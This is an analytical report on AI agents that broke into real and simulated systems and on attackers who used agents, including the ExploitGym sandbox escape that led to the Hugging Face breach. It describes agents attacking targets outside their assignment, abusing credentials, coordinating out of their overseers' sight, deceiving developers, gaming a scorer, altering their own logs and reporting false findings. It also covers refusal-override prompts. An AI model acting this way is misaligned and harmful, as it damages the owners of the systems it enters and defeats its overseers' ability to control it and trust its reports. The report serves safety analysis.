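In September 2026 AISI published a test of whether models would attack targets outside their assignment. It gave them a security task that covered only certain targets, in a simulation with no connection to the real internet. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI first gave the agent a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task.

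Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside its assignment in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker gets malicious code into software that other people depend on. These attacks had several dependent stages, in which the agent chose a target, won the trust of simulated developers under false identities, and got its code accepted.

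The 29.2% figure includes only completed attacks, so GPT-6 Astra must have started attacks at least that often. Completion rates alone don't show whether the rise from one model to the next reflects a greater inclination to go out of scope, a greater ability to finish, or both. GPT-5.5 might not have tried, or it might have tried and failed, which would still be a warning.

GPT-6 Astra asked for permission before some of its attacks. The simulation sent an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. These runs may show a poor grasp of authorization more than a willingness to defy it, though the two earlier models never asked at all, and the distinction would matter little to the owner of the attacked software. Even after AISI reworded the instructions to say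 that only the listed, local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed attacks on simulated outside targets, so unclear wording can't explain all of the attacks.

The test has important limits. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. It named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were artificial. A model that believes nothing real is at stake may be more willing to attack. However, AISI judged from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model could possibly attempt this outside a simulation, and AISI's own test agents had already taken unsanctioned action on the live internet. The agent was also already doing offensive security work when it went too far, while an agent that a company uses to match invoices has no such push towards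 attacking anything.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are compatible with AISI's because OpenAI's simulation sampled everyday work, while AISI based its test situations on earlier incidents in which models had gone wrong. A model could overstep less often in ordinary work and still be more likely to complete an attack in situations like those AISI tested. After publishing the card, OpenAI added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

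## What have agents done to real systems without being told to?

Between April and July 2026, agents from at least three developers entered real computer systems that nobody had asked them to enter. Most of the agents were taking security tests, and one was researching public spending on medicine. Unlike the simulated networks, which no security staff watched, these systems had owners who could notice and respond. The incidents therefore give some idea of how far agents get against real defences and how long people take to stop them.

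### How the Hugging Face intrusion began

The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 security tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sealed environment without internet access. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

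Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another. Each was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that some model had solved.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the episode from outside OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

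The agents shared one service, an internal server that supplied them with software packages. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another there, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. On 26 June, agents turned the limited login that OpenAI had issued to all of them into administrator access. This was credential abuse, because OpenAI had given them the login for another purpose.

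OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the server. Responders then found the unauthorised administrator account, rebuilt the server without the shared login, and let security tests resume on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet through the rebuilt server less than two days after it came online.

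### Five days of intrusion

The table gives the main stages, using OpenAI's timeline and, for the message board and the lock-out, the account by Wijk and colleagues.

| Time (UTC) | Stage |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 00:06 | Internet access from the sealed environment |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | Main message board set up |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Discovery of 14 working Hugging Face user logins, exposed in public data |
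| 11 July, 04:38 | First disclosure of Hugging Face's own production credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | First commands run on a Hugging Face production system |
| 12 July, early morning | Administrator-level access to several groups of servers |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Private source code copied |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out |

About 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle users' datasets) and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. The agents went from running their first commands on one worker to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

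Many of their attempts failed. Hugging Face's systems rejected some agents as bots, and others never got access to the private datasets they had requested. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed a change, but the proposal was closed and never reached Hugging Face's live software.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably shut them down. Most of the attack's agents had therefore stopped before Hugging Face revoked their access. Some of those still running mistook the revoked access for an outage and decided to wait.

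### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. It locked the agents out about two days after its systems first disclosed production credentials, and it announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI identified its agents' role after they had compromised its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took administrator control of a group of OpenAI's servers. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies matched their evidence.

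In the retry model, the attempt ends as soon as somebody notices a failure, but at OpenAI people noticed several times and the agents carried on. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, but people investigated the 27 June alert and let the run continue.

### What the agents were after

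Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the secret string for any task without breaking into anything. They had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained the string, so they didn't simply submit it. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such check, and agents could have had perfect scores by submitting the strings. Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search.

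Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions was the main motive for about 30%. Two thirds also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials that might be useful later. OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking for answers online. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test, and neither account identifies a wish to harm Hugging Face.

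The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One declined to take part, and another held back from actions that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email a dataset's owner, but dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. These concerns rarely changed what the agents did, however, and no agent alerted a human. Some also interfered with the records of their own actions, mainly to mislead the automated scorer.

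OpenAI wrote that the group "successfully completed its objectives". The agents did break in, but their purpose was to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues saw little come out of Hugging Face that would have helped with that.

### How the group overcame individual failures

Compounding errors limit a single agent because it must get through every stage itself, but the agents on the board could continue from the furthest point any of them had reached. One agent found the logins and, a day later, the first way to extract production credentials. Another reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others changed course to build on it. A different agent was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's systems.

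Sharing of this kind changes the arithmetic. Let N agents each complete any one of n stages with probability p. If they work separately, the chance that at least one finishes is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

If they share every success, the chance that the group finishes is

(1 − (1 − p)^N)ⁿ

With ten agents, ten stages and a 50% chance of passing each stage, the chance that at least one agent finishes is about 1% if they work separately and 99% if they share information. Both formulas assume, too optimistically, that agents' errors are independent and that one agent's failure doesn't hurt the others. The belief in the non-existent check, for example, was an error that many copies of a model made together, and sharing information spread it.

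The agents also divided up the work. While it was active, a coordinator with a large budget sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. It had taken over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and much less budget left, so the work continued after the agent that began it had stopped. Agents specialised in particular parts of the attack, and some used up their own chances of passing on experiments that could help only the others. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

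The organisation was far from smooth:

- One agent asked whether anyone objected to a risky action, waited about 40 seconds, and went ahead.
- Another posted under a different agent's name by accident and set off an action that nobody wanted.
- An agent volunteered to test a way of resetting its environment and permanently disabled itself.
- Several groups confidently predicted when resets would occur and were wrong.

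These mistakes ended individual runs or wasted hours, but the attack continued because hundreds of agents were working on it. A lone agent that made any of these mistakes might have had to start again.

The attack may have been less impressive than it sounds. Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their account. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they warned that its summaries might exaggerate the agents' coordination. The main facts of the intrusion are better supported, because OpenAI and Hugging Face could compare their evidence.

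### Other intrusions

The other known cases involved fewer agents, and most were shorter. The first row repeats the Hugging Face case for comparison.

| Target | Model | Setting | Length | Furthest stage | Detection and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI research model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Security test, many agents | 8–13 July | Administrator access, private code copied | Locked out by owner; traced to OpenAI a week later |
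| Open-source project and other targets | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | AISI security test | 25–28 July | Malicious code submitted for approval | Refused by a human reviewer; AISI stopped all runs |
| Company sharing a fictional target's name | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic security test, four runs | Not stated | Credentials and several hundred database rows | Unnoticed until Anthropic's July review |
| Security company | Mythos 5 | Anthropic security test, one run | Malicious package online for about an hour | Further access with stolen credentials | Package removed automatically; intrusion found in the same review |
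| Third company | Anthropic research model | Anthropic security test, one run | Not stated | One online application | Agent stopped by itself; found in the same review |
| Three companies | Google's Gemini | Security test | May; length not stated | Access to company systems | Not stated |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI internal agent | Research task | 19 June, before dawn | Internal files read, test file written | OpenAI's August review; no sign of continuing access |

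AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs, and other models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. It kept going after people publicly questioned it, and it considered starting again under a new name. The reviewer refused the code. AISI says the most serious attempts failed and it found no resulting harm, though some actions had a limited effect on real systems. It also thought that several attempts nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on people being alert.

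AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first unsanctioned actions, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Some instructions had misled agents into believing they couldn't solve the task within its limits, but other agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which the company began two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The review found six runs in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

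The six runs went differently once the model had reason to think its target was real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and did not stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack if it were on the real internet, but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it realised its target had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic cautions against reading a trend into three uncontrolled cases.

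The Mythos 5 run is also one of the clearest examples of a single agent recovering from failure. It needed an account to publish its malicious package, and each requirement for the account had a further requirement. After several failures, including attempts to get money, it went back and found a way around the whole sequence. The package then ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that Mythos 5 had not known about, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company. This took persistence and backtracking, which the agents of 2025 mostly lacked, as well as luck, since the agent had not chosen the company as a target.

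This report has only an outline of the Google case. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian article from bzh.life that draws on Reuters, says that Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May. It also says that people regard this as the first known case of its kind. However, Anthropic's earliest incident was in April.

### The Medicare portal

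In the Medicare case, which involved the shortest chain of steps and the most ordinary assignment, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes the company as saying that the task was part of an internal evaluation in which models looked up answers to questions about Australia. The agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

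Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly refused the agent and the agent found a way around the refusals. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and wrote a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records or credentials, or kept any access.

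The agent tried one source, failed, moved to another, and got around a control there, apparently to answer a question. It didn't need a password or a long plan.

The people in charge of the portal did not know about the breach. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

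### How close is this to an ordinary agent at work?

The July intrusions are a poor model of one agent using an employee's login, partly because the agents in the security tests already had instructions to attack something, as in AISI's simulation of out-of-scope attacks. OpenAI also gave some agents far larger budgets than its public products allow, and found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board.

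Safeguards were also missing. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions it uses in public products. It also found that a second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run tested. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. These are the companies' own assessments, and no outside group has reported repeating them.

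Even a large reduction in this behaviour may leave a problem for an organisation that runs many agents. If the 21% rate for Mythos 5 in AISI's test fell a hundredfold, to 0.21%, 10,000 comparably difficult tasks would still produce about 21 cases. The true number would probably be lower, because ordinary office tasks are much less likely to provoke this behaviour. But everyday work also includes missing files, broken tools and impossible requests, and impossible requests drove much of the Hugging Face attack.

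GPT-5.6 Sol's record is more relevant to ordinary use than the research model's, because the public can use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its agents played a small part at Hugging Face. One repeated a break-in that other agents had worked out and gained a temporary login to one machine, but the system denied its attempts to go further. Other GPT-5.6 Sol agents used credentials from Hugging Face's systems to read a few rows of private data, and one had found its credential on the message board. On this evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol could misuse access once it had it, but did little to find a way in.

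An agent that starts with a broad-access login does not need to break in. The Hugging Face attackers took more than three days after reaching the internet to obtain their first production credentials.

Nobody can yet say how often agents overstep in this way. A letter to OpenAI published by the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises the company for not disclosing how many times in the past year an internally deployed model acted outside its authorised boundary. The known cases are also incomplete, because developers found most of them by searching their own records. Neither of the two victims Anthropic could reach had noticed anything.

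## How much of a real intrusion can an agent run for a human attacker?

In the unprompted intrusions, nobody helped when an agent failed. A human attacker can help, so the main question about a directed intrusion is how much of the work the attacker still has to do. Since late 2025, security companies and AI developers have described enough of these operations to give a rough answer.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

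Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group called GTG-1002. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so most of the attacks probably failed.

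Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80–90% of the tactical work on its own and that people supplied 10–20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which reached several operations per second at their peak. A person can't work that fast, so software must have been running the attacks. But an estimate based on volume gives little weight to a decision that takes a person one minute, even if much of the attack depends on it.

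People made the most consequential decisions. They chose the targets and got Claude to cooperate by presenting the attacks as defensive testing. They also approved the move from scouting a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of data to take.

These approvals took little time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data from a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes. At the upper end of these ranges, ten hours of agent work needed half an hour of a person's time. An operator who only did these reviews could supervise 16 such pairs of jobs in an eight-hour day, so the approvals did little to limit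 the scale of the campaign.

The campaign is weaker evidence that one agent can follow a long plan on its own, because software around Claude split each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and moved the work from one phase to the next. Claude also kept written records throughout, so an operation could resume after an interruption without anyone reconstructing it. These measures dealt with some of the failures that ruin long benchmark runs, such as losing track of the goal. Anthropic also saw signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term use, so people may have taken over the longest stage.

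Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks but did not publish an error rate.

The false credentials also weaken the idea that break-ins give an agent unusually clear feedback, because the agent may misreport the result of a login or never try it. Suppose that 90% of an agent's reported successes are real, and that it builds each stage on the last without checking. The chance that five reported successes are all real is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An operator who tests each claim can catch most of the false ones in a few minutes.

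### Operations lasting hours

By 2026, attackers were giving agents larger parts of an operation. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a case from Google Threat Intelligence Group in which a financially motivated attacker used several agents to collect thousands of third-party credentials. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then set up the agents with a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions. ITPro reports that the six hours included planning and building the operation as well as running it, and that the agents fixed problems without manual help.

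Collecting one credential seldom depends on having collected the one before, so on METR's measure, collecting thousands is a much shorter task than the total suggests. The case is good evidence that agents can keep a large operation running for hours and repair its faults, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they can complete a long chain of dependent stages.

A ransomware attack investigated by Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is better evidence on that point. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes an intrusion that went from a first foothold to administrator credentials, then to the victim company's software release systems and AI services, with each stage using what the previous one had found. The attack took less than ten hours, and Unit 42 estimates that human operators would normally need about two weeks.

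In METR's terms, two weeks of work is about 80 hours for one person, twice the working week reported for the best models on METR's tests. But the two weeks are an estimate, and one success isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Unit 42 calls the breach autonomous but also reports that the attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions. It doesn't say how many of those decisions there were, so the intrusion could have been one long run or a series of short ones with a person choosing what came next.

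### Operations lasting days

A case from the security company Barracuda is closer to credential abuse because it began with a valid key. Black Engineer reports that the attack started from an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before detection. It links the case to ARTEX, an agent framework that its developer released in July 2026 for security testing. The framework records what its agents have found and assigns the next task only after the previous one has succeeded. The account is second-hand and leaves out what the human attacker did, so the attacker may have intervened many times during the 44 hours.

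@IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese article on findings by Google and the FBI, describes other attacks with the same framework. In one campaign, getting from the first compromised account to deep access usually took about four hours, and 15 minutes at the fastest. Some attempts failed because the agents lacked permissions or because security software stopped them from spreading. Errors in one victim's logs suggest that several agents had overwritten one another's work. The framework responded to errors by rebuilding its scripts and changing how it ran them.

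The longest of these operations lasted more than two weeks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Malbear Labs, a security research group, found more than 70 transcripts of an agent's sessions in an unprotected directory. The agent was attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations it hosted. It ran on DeepSeek Flash, with instructions written to override the model's refusals, and Malbear found no refusals in the transcripts.

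The operator sent short messages such as "Go on" and "Stop". They also told the agent which part of the network to attack, put three machines off limits and followed up on the agent's list of weaknesses. Malbear concluded that the operator had left the intrusion to the agent and checked on it only occasionally. The agent changed its approach without being told to when security software blocked one attempt, and it wrote a replacement when the software blocked one of its tools.

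This is some of the clearest evidence of an agent recovering from setbacks during a real attack. However, the work was split into seventy sessions over a little more than two weeks, about five a day, and each new session gave the operator a chance to correct the agent. The agent also attempted much more than it achieved. Malbear listed more than a dozen other weaknesses that the agent targeted, found or had tools for, and marked none of them as exploited.

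The attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 lasted four days and came in 12 waves. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents started from one government portal, mapped 21 connected systems, compromised 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. It calls the attack "near-autonomous" because people chose the targets, set the objectives and assembled the software.

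The evidence behind these accounts varies a great deal.

| Operation | Length | Confirmed or observed | Claimed or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Sessions spanning several days | A handful of intrusions; volume and speed of requests to Claude | Claude's own reports of its findings, some of them false |
| Google's credential case | Under six hours | Google's investigators traced the break-in and the agents' work | How many of the credentials worked |
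| Unit 42's ransomware case | Under ten hours | Calls to several AI models at once; notes passed between agents | The attacker's description of the tools, given during negotiations; an 80-page list of exploited weaknesses left by the agent |
| Barracuda case | 44 hours | About ten cloud accounts, in a second-hand account | How much a person directed the agents |
| European telecom | More than two weeks | Session transcripts and the operator's messages | Access to millions of patient records; breaches at all 13 hosted organisations |
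| Taiwan's government | Four days | The digital ministry confirmed the attack | One security firm's analysis of how the agents worked, and who was behind them |

The ransomware attacker had a reason to exaggerate during negotiations, but Unit 42 saw calls to several models, which is consistent with the attacker's account. Malbear has not said whether it checked the agent's claims about the telecom operation with any victim. GTG-1002's agent invented credentials, so an agent's report of millions of patient records should also be treated with caution.

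### Where people had to step in

Human interventions after an agent got stuck are better evidence of what it couldn't do than human approvals, which operators may require even when the agent would have succeeded without them. GTG-1002's operators, for example, may have kept control over the use of stolen credentials because a mistake could have exposed them, or because they didn't trust Claude's claims.

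Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports one such case, in which a lone Chinese-speaking operator's agent failed against its first target, looked for more valuable ones and picked another without being told to. When login checks blocked the agent's attempts, the operator took over and attacked different systems by hand. According to Tenable, the operator's confirmed successes came from this manual work and included data theft from three targets and the ability to run commands on 11 others.

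In other operations, people did less once the attack was under way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, finds that people mainly set the targets and reviewed the data that agents had taken. After one criminal group breached a software provider, agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. In a Russian espionage campaign, the human operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions for the agents' workflows.

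Agents can also correct some mistakes faster than a person could notice them. In a database extortion campaign described by Tenable, an agent worked out why one of its steps had failed and issued a corrected version within 31 seconds. A failed step gives a clear signal, but none of these accounts shows an agent finding a mistake without such a signal, such as a false belief about which data was valuable.

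It can be hard to tell how much of an attack the agent carried out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* describes an extortion attack in which one person compromised a company's cloud systems in 72 hours. Sygnia, the security company that investigated, refers to "AI-assisted or agentic workflows", which could mean either a person using AI to work faster or an agent doing the work.

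Most of the known operations also used models weaker than the best available. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and the telecom attacker used a DeepSeek model. No known attacker-directed intrusion has matched the strongest cyber range result, GPT-6 Astra's record on Zero Energy. These cases may therefore understate what a frontier agent could do for an attacker who got past its safeguards.

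### Google's two statements on autonomy

Google has made two statements about autonomous attacks that seem to conflict. In September 2026, it said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention*. By November, it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time," according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*.

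The September statement covered whole operations and accompanied a report on the second quarter of 2026. That report included the six-hour credential case, in which a person had written the prompt and the agents' instructions. The November statement covered a later quarter and only two stages of an attack, finding a flaw and exploiting it. Both can be true, because an attacker can automate the break-in and still direct everything that follows.

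The November evidence came from an exposed server holding a system of agents that looked for flaws in popular web applications, wrote attacks and launched them. A person had built the system, which was labeled a pilot in a comment in its settings. The server also held data stolen from victims, but that alone does not show that the agents took it without help. The finding also does not cover the later stages of an intrusion, such as extending access, choosing what to steal or demanding payment.

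The security company CloudSEK makes a broader claim than any in Google's September statement. It describes an operator who assigned work to a group of agents that then ran an entire intrusion unattended. But CloudSEK relied on the operator's exposed files and did not contact any victim's systems, so its evidence comes only from the attacker's side.

### Missing failures and missing successes

None of these cases can give a success rate, because failed operations seldom lead to an investigation. Republic World's *China-Aligned Hackers Used AI Tool To Target Over 2,250 Cloud Environments Worldwide* reports that one group used ARTEX in a campaign that tried to enter more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems through a single software provider. Microsoft specified that this figure counts attempts, not breaches. If 1% had succeeded, there would be about 22 breaches to investigate, and a reader who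 saw only those would conclude that the agents were reliable, even though more than 2,200 attempts had failed.

The record also omits successful intrusions that nobody noticed, which biases it in the other direction. An attacker who used an agent well, took data quietly and never asked for money might not appear in any report. AI developers also see only the use of their own models. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, so its sample excludes anyone it failed to detect. It also says the cases in its September 2026 report are notable and novel examples, not typical misuse.

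Much of what is known about human involvement comes from attackers' carelessness. The telecom transcripts, Google's November server and CloudSEK's files all came from systems that the attackers had left open. In the lone operator's case, according to CybersecAsia, the agent had accidentally published the operator's working files, including target lists and session logs. More careful attackers may supervise their agents more closely, or have agents that need less supervision.

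## Does the need to stay hidden make misuse harder?

An agent can complete every stage of a misuse attempt and still be detected. Its chance of succeeding covertly is the chance that it finishes multiplied by the chance that nobody notices for as long as the purpose requires. Capability tests mostly measure whether an agent finishes. No security staff responded to alarms on AISI's cyber ranges, and nearly all of METR's tasks carry no penalty for a mistake, so a high score on either may overstate how often an agent would succeed unnoticed.

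In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at short network attacks 98% of the time and at evading detection 56% of the time. If those results were independent, it would complete a short attack undetected about 55% of the time.

### How noisy are agents?

Analysts at Google Threat Intelligence Group reached a similar view from real intrusions. In the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (16 November 2026), they judged that the agent frameworks attackers now use "trade stealth for velocity". According to Help Net Security, the frameworks leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. The speed of an attack can also reveal that software is doing the work, as it did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

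Some of this noise may come from the frameworks rather than the models. Several attackers used open-source tools built for security testing, and authorized testers often have little need to hide. Investigators also see noisy intrusions more often than quiet ones, so the known cases would look noisy even if some agents were quiet. Google expects the activity to become stealthier as the frameworks and the models behind them improve.

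Detecting a noisy intruder also does little to protect an organisation if the harm is already done. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, handled several cases in 2026 in which attackers broke into cloud systems to use the victims' AI models. In one, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) used leaked credentials to make millions of calls to models in about 24 hours before the credentials stopped working. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day. A botnet isn't an agent, but these cases show how much an intruder with a working credential can take without trying to stay hidden.

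### How long do defenders take?

Dwell time is how long an intruder goes undetected after getting in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median in Mandiant's 2025 investigations was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, probably because attackers had become better at evading defences. For espionage the median was 122 days. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%, and learned of the intrusion from outside in the rest. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that more intrusions went undiscovered for between a week and six months than in 2024.

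These figures are for human intruders, and Mandiant did not regard 2025 as the year breaches became the direct result of AI. Agents' operations can be much shorter. Google's credential-theft case took under six hours, Unit 42's ransomware case under ten, and one criminal group's token thefts about 34 hours. All three attackers would have finished long before defenders noticed if detection took the usual 14 days.

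Defenders might notice a noisy agent sooner, however. Hugging Face locked out OpenAI's agents about two days after its systems first disclosed production credentials, a seventh of Mandiant's median. A rough calculation shows how much difference that makes. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and the median dwell time is m days, the chance of staying hidden for T days is

2^(−T/m)

| Time the misuse must stay hidden | Median of 2 days | Median of 14 days | Median of 122 days |
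|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 87% | 98% | over 99% |
| 2 days | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 30 days | under 0.1% | 23% | 84% |
| 90 days | under 0.1% | 1% | 60% |

An agent that people notice seven times as fast as a typical human intruder would still have an 87% chance of staying hidden through a ten-hour operation, but almost no chance of staying hidden for a month. The need for secrecy therefore makes long misuse much harder, but misuse that ends within a day only slightly harder.

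The chance of discovery probably varies in practice. Mandiant's medians also leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the real chances of staying hidden are probably higher than the table suggests. Some intruders have stayed for nearly 400 days. Kutscher points out that organisations often keep logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find such an intruder they may be unable to tell how it got in.

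Faster detection would help only if defenders also responded quickly. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, who argues that defenders will need their own agents because manual effort cannot keep up.

### An insider whose work is on record

An agent that misuses a login its owner gave it is more like a dishonest employee than a burglar. The nearest human comparison in Mandiant's data is the North Korean IT workers who get jobs at Western companies under false pretences. They also went undetected for a median of 122 days. Their employers had given them accounts, so much of what they did would have looked like ordinary work.

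But an agent's operator can record far more about it than an employer knows about a member of staff. The record may include every command the agent runs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. When staff let an agent use an employee's login, the two look alike in system logs, so this record may be the only evidence of which one acted.

A transcript helps protect people only once someone reads it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its models during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which happened in January, before the other three. Anthropic's July review missed it because the automated search overlooked a set of transcripts, and staff found it in August while gathering material for METR.

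Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. An operator can evidently check that many transcripts, but Anthropic did so about seven months after the January intrusion.

The models in these cases do not seem to have been hiding. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the sessions involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work and that it had found no evidence of attempts to evade oversight. In one session, a model used a password it had discovered to get administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed system settings and viewed someone's personal information. If an agent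 can do all this openly and go unnoticed for months, the need to stay hidden does little to make misuse harder where nobody is monitoring.

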